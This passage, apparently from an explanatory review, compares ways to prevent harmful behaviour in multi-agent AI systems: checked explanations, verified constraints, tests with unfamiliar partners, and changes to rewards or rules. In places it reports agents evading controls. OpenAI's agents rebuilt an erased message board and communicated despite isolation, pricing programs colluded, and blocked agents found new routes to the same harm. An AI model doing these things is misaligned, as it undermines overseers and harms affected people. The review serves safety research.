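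Explanations from a language model without a checking procedure scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness. Asking the model to reflect on its draft raised faithfulness only to 0.18. The researchers' own method, which splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent, raised it to 0.46. To test the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, for example, the method can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe.

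The gain is large, although more than half of the predictions were still wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation with a few simple, directly tested claims may also lead to easier questions. They tested only single agents. With several agents, researchers would also have to decide how the others respond in each altered situation.

Explanations may also be least accurate when people need them most. *xSRL* (2024) presents a method for explaining the safety of a single agent's decisions. Its explanations scored 63.4 per cent for matching the agent's actions in normal operation, but 42.8 per cent when the agent was under attack.

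### From an explanation to prevention

Even a faithful explanation of harmful behaviour does not prevent the harm by itself. The developer must also make a change that addresses the cause, and then check that the agents don't learn another way to cause the same harm.

Researchers have identified causes in small systems. Altmann and colleagues, for example, traced the jam at the door to what each agent's rewards left out. Researchers have also made changes that worked, including the repairs to the grid worlds. Banerjee's protection for sellers that undercut their rivals was a stronger test, because the sellers trained with it and could have found a way around it. It still lowered prices, but the test was fairly mild because the sellers could not observe the protection.

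For larger networks, using explanations to change behaviour is mostly a proposal. Poupart and colleagues suggest editing trained policies to remove dangerous behaviour without retraining, but they do not demonstrate this in a group of agents. Some researchers judge explanations of single agents by retraining the agent at the moments the explanation identifies as critical and checking whether its performance improves. This shows that explanations can be useful to developers, but an agent that earns more reward doesn't necessarily cause less harm.

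Researchers have rarely tested whether agents find another route to the same harm after one is blocked, though there is reason to expect they will. After the hiders in hide-and-seek learned to lock the ramps away, the seekers needed about 270 million more games to learn to ride boxes to the shelter. A developer who had locked the ramps and watched for 200 million games would have thought the shelter was safe. OpenAI's agents were much faster and had a new message board within about a day after OpenAI erased the messages of earlier agents.

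A few harmless training runs are not enough for this check, because a rare habit may not appear in them. If the habit still develops in 5 per cent of runs after a repair, the developer needs 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That is practical for two robots in a storeroom, but training a large language model 59 times to check one repair is impractical.

Studies of small systems provide evidence for each part of the chain, but no study has followed the whole chain for a harmful strategy in a large group. Relying on explanations may still be reasonable, because the alternatives also have gaps and are not clearly better.

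### Constraints verified before training

Constraints can protect people and equipment while the agents are still learning, whatever the agents' networks contain. Riley (2022) describes a four-stage procedure in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*. The developer first lists the goals, costs and dangers of the task. She then builds a simplified model in which, for example, "go from room A to room B" replaces the individual steps. A model checker then searches this model for plans that meet the requirements and offer the best compromises between safety and other goals. Finally, the developer chooses a plan and removes every action that would violate it from the agents' options. The agents then learn as usual with the remaining actions.

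Riley tested this on simulated robots that patrol a nuclear power plant. In one layout, two robots had to visit eight points three times each. Two of the points were in a radioactive area, and the total risk of damage had to stay below 10 per cent. Riley got this total by adding the risks of all the visits. Seven visits with a 1 per cent risk each would count as 7 per cent, slightly more than the true probability of 6.8 per cent that at least one of them causes damage.

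Robots without constraints received a penalty when radiation damaged them, but they repeatedly exceeded the limit, even late in training. The constrained robots stayed at about 7 per cent throughout all 300 training episodes in all five runs. They used more battery power than the unconstrained robots for the first 200 episodes and then improved sharply. The method also worked with three learning algorithms in a second layout, where the limit was 20 per cent. In a third layout, with three robots, the verified plan sent the best-shielded robot to most of the radioactive points.

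This is the strongest protection any of these approaches offers, and it doesn't require anyone to understand what the robots have learned. If the model checker finds no acceptable plan, the developer also learns, before the system does any damage, that she should not use it.

But the proof applies to the simplified model, and Riley states that it guarantees nothing if the model is wrong. No constraint covers a danger that the model leaves out. In another of his tests, three agents had to collect flags while avoiding surveillance cameras. They met the safety requirement, but early in training they got in each other's way and struggled to leave their starting rooms. The model included rooms and cameras but not agents blocking each other, so it could not rule this out. One of Riley's extensions updates the model when an agent notices a new danger, but this works only if the agent's sensors can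 recognise it as dangerous.

The approach is also hard to scale. The model grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Riley used at most three. The available tools had difficulty with more than two requirements at a time.

### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Developers can also look for failures without knowing in advance what they will be. Melting Pot, a collection of tests that Leibo and other researchers at DeepMind released in 2021, does this by testing agents alongside unfamiliar ones. Developers train their agents together in an environment, and the testers then put some of them into the same environment with agents that the testers trained separately and kept out of the developers' training. In some tests the developers' agents are in the majority, and in others they are newcomers in an established group. The score is the average reward of the developers' agents.

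The first version had more than 80 tests, and the researchers found weaknesses in standard learning methods that had not been apparent in training. A later version has more than 250 tests. The Concordia contest of 2024 applied a similar idea to language-model agents. The Hanabi agents show how large such a weakness can be, since they scored much lower with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves.

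The best argument for testing agents with unfamiliar partners is that these partners can create situations no developer would have thought to list. Testers don't need to look inside the agents, and they can reuse the same partners for every new group. However, the tests reveal only failures that one of the chosen partners provokes. Scoring agents by reward is another weakness, because an agent that exploits the others may score well.

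Some harm also occurs only among agents that have learned together. The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, for example, lost most of their extra profit when paired with new partners. A regulator who tested the programs only in such pairings would have seen something close to competition and approved them, but they would have kept prices high with their usual partners. Tests should therefore include the partners that the agents will actually encounter. If the agents can still learn, the tests should also run long enough for new partners to adapt to each other.

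### Changing the rules or the rewards

In many of the cases so far, the agents did harm because it brought them more reward. A designer can then look for a change that makes harmless behaviour more rewarding. Suppose the two storeroom robots can deliver the box in three steps across the walkway or in six steps around it. With the rewards from the first example, the short way has a return of 4.58 and the long way 0.63. A penalty for crossing must therefore reduce the return by more than 3.95. If the sensor detects only half of the crossings, the penalty must be twice as large. After retraining the robots with the penalty, the designer checks which way they go.

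She can also change the rules so that agents gain nothing from the behaviour. In Anthropic's job queue, agents that sent more requests could expect more places. If the queue gave every agent an equal share however often it asked, sending more requests would be pointless. The effect of changing the conditions was measured in Gathering, where agents attacked each other less when apples grew back faster.

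Such changes affect all agents in the environment, including those whose networks nobody is allowed to inspect, and they work against every convention that depends on the same reward. Designing them requires understanding the game, but usually not what any agent has learned. In special cases they can be proven to work, as with the pricing programs that cannot collude.

The hard part is finding the right change. A penalty in the reward was not enough for Riley's unconstrained robots, perhaps because it was too small or because damage was too rare for them to learn from. He says that balancing rewards against penalties usually takes a lot of trial and error. A penalty also covers only the outcome the designer attached it to, so robots that no longer cross the walkway may start squeezing past a forklift.

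A map of who influences whom could help designers foresee some of these problems. According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems have developed a graphical language for drawing these maps. They look for patterns that tend to cause trouble, such as agents that learn from each other's output, groups that keep reinforcing the same signals, or many agents that depend on one resource. They illustrated the method with two scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system. The method could reveal a type of risk before anyone has seen a failure, but the scenarios do not show how often it would be right.

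### Where a constraint is enough

The table compares the approaches. The entries on scale refer to what researchers have demonstrated so far.

| Approach | What people must know in advance | When it acts | What it guarantees | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the harm and removing its cause | Which behaviour is harmful | After the behaviour has begun to appear | Nothing, until retrained agents pass a check | Mostly small groups; very costly for large language models |
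| Verified constraints | The relevant places, actions and dangers | From the start of training | A limit on the risks in the model, if the model is accurate | At most three agents and about two requirements in Riley's tests |
| Unfamiliar partners | What counts as a bad result, and which partners to include | After training, before release | Nothing about partners outside the test | Hundreds of tests are feasible, but they cover few of the possible groups |
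| New rules or rewards | Which outcome to prevent and why it pays | Before training, or when the new rules take effect | Usually nothing; a proof in special cases | Well, if one rule can apply to every agent |

If people can describe the harm exactly and enforce a limit on it, they don't need to know why agents would cause it. A barrier that keeps the box off the walkway works whether robot 1 leads, robot 2 leads or both count to twenty. Reconstructing their training first would waste time, and someone could get hurt in the meantime. But the limit has to hold in practice, and OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to be isolated from each other.

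We need to understand what caused an outcome when the cause determines whether the outcome is harmful or which remedy will work. For example, when pricing programs charge high prices, the remedy depends on whether they do so because rivals would retaliate against a price cut or because they haven't found a cut that would be profitable. Even then, a regulator can find out which is true by experimenting with the trained programs, without a record of how they learned.

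A record of training is more likely to be worth the effort of keeping when the cause of the behaviour is something agents carry into every new environment. If language-model agents have learned in training to put the group's aims above their own tasks, closing one message board or adding a penalty in one market will not change that. Their developer would need to find out which part of training encouraged this and then check that retraining without it helps.

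Unforeseen harm is the hardest case for all four approaches. A constraint or penalty can't refer to an event missing from the model, and an explanation usually starts with a behaviour someone has already noticed. Tests with a wide range of partners are the most likely to produce such a behaviour before release. Someone then has to understand what happened well enough to describe the danger in terms that a barrier, a model checker or a reward can use.
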